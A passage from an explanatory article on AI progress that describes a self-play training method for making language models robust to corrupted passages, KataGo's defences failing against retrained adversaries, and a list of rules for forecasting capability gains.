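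At first the solver almost never recovers. The training method compares attempts within a group and reinforces the ones that did better than average, so the solver learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of recovery and each group has eight attempts, 92 percent of groups contain no success. Li and colleagues therefore show the model the original and corrupted passages side by side, ask it to write a repair, and train it to imitate that repair when it sees only the corrupted version.

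The method made four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters more robust and often improved their accuracy on clean questions. But the polluter and the solver share the same weights, so they may have the same blind spots. KataGo's defences also worked against the attackers they had trained on, but they failed against new ones. A harder test would freeze the finished model and train a separate attacker against it.

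### Rules for a forecaster

1. Name the clock. "Fast" can refer to months, training compute or the number of attempts. A forecast in months also needs an estimate of how quickly developers will add compute and improve their methods.
2. Plot strength against the logarithm of training compute where the data exist, on a scale that does not run out at 100 percent. Then ask how many more tenfold increases developers can afford.
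3. Watch thresholds before a system crosses them. A model that solves one problem in eleven has odds of 1 to 10. On equally hard problems, a tenfold improvement in those odds would let it solve half, and another tenfold improvement would let it solve ten in eleven.
4. Look for the automatic verdict. Where there is none, start from results on real work instead of extrapolating from benchmarks.
5. Ask for results against a trained opponent as well as an average score, and ask how much compute the opponent's training used. Retrained adversaries beat KataGo's improved versions with roughly a tenth of the compute that had gone into training them, so a test with a much smaller budget, or with old attacks only, would have been falsely reassuring.
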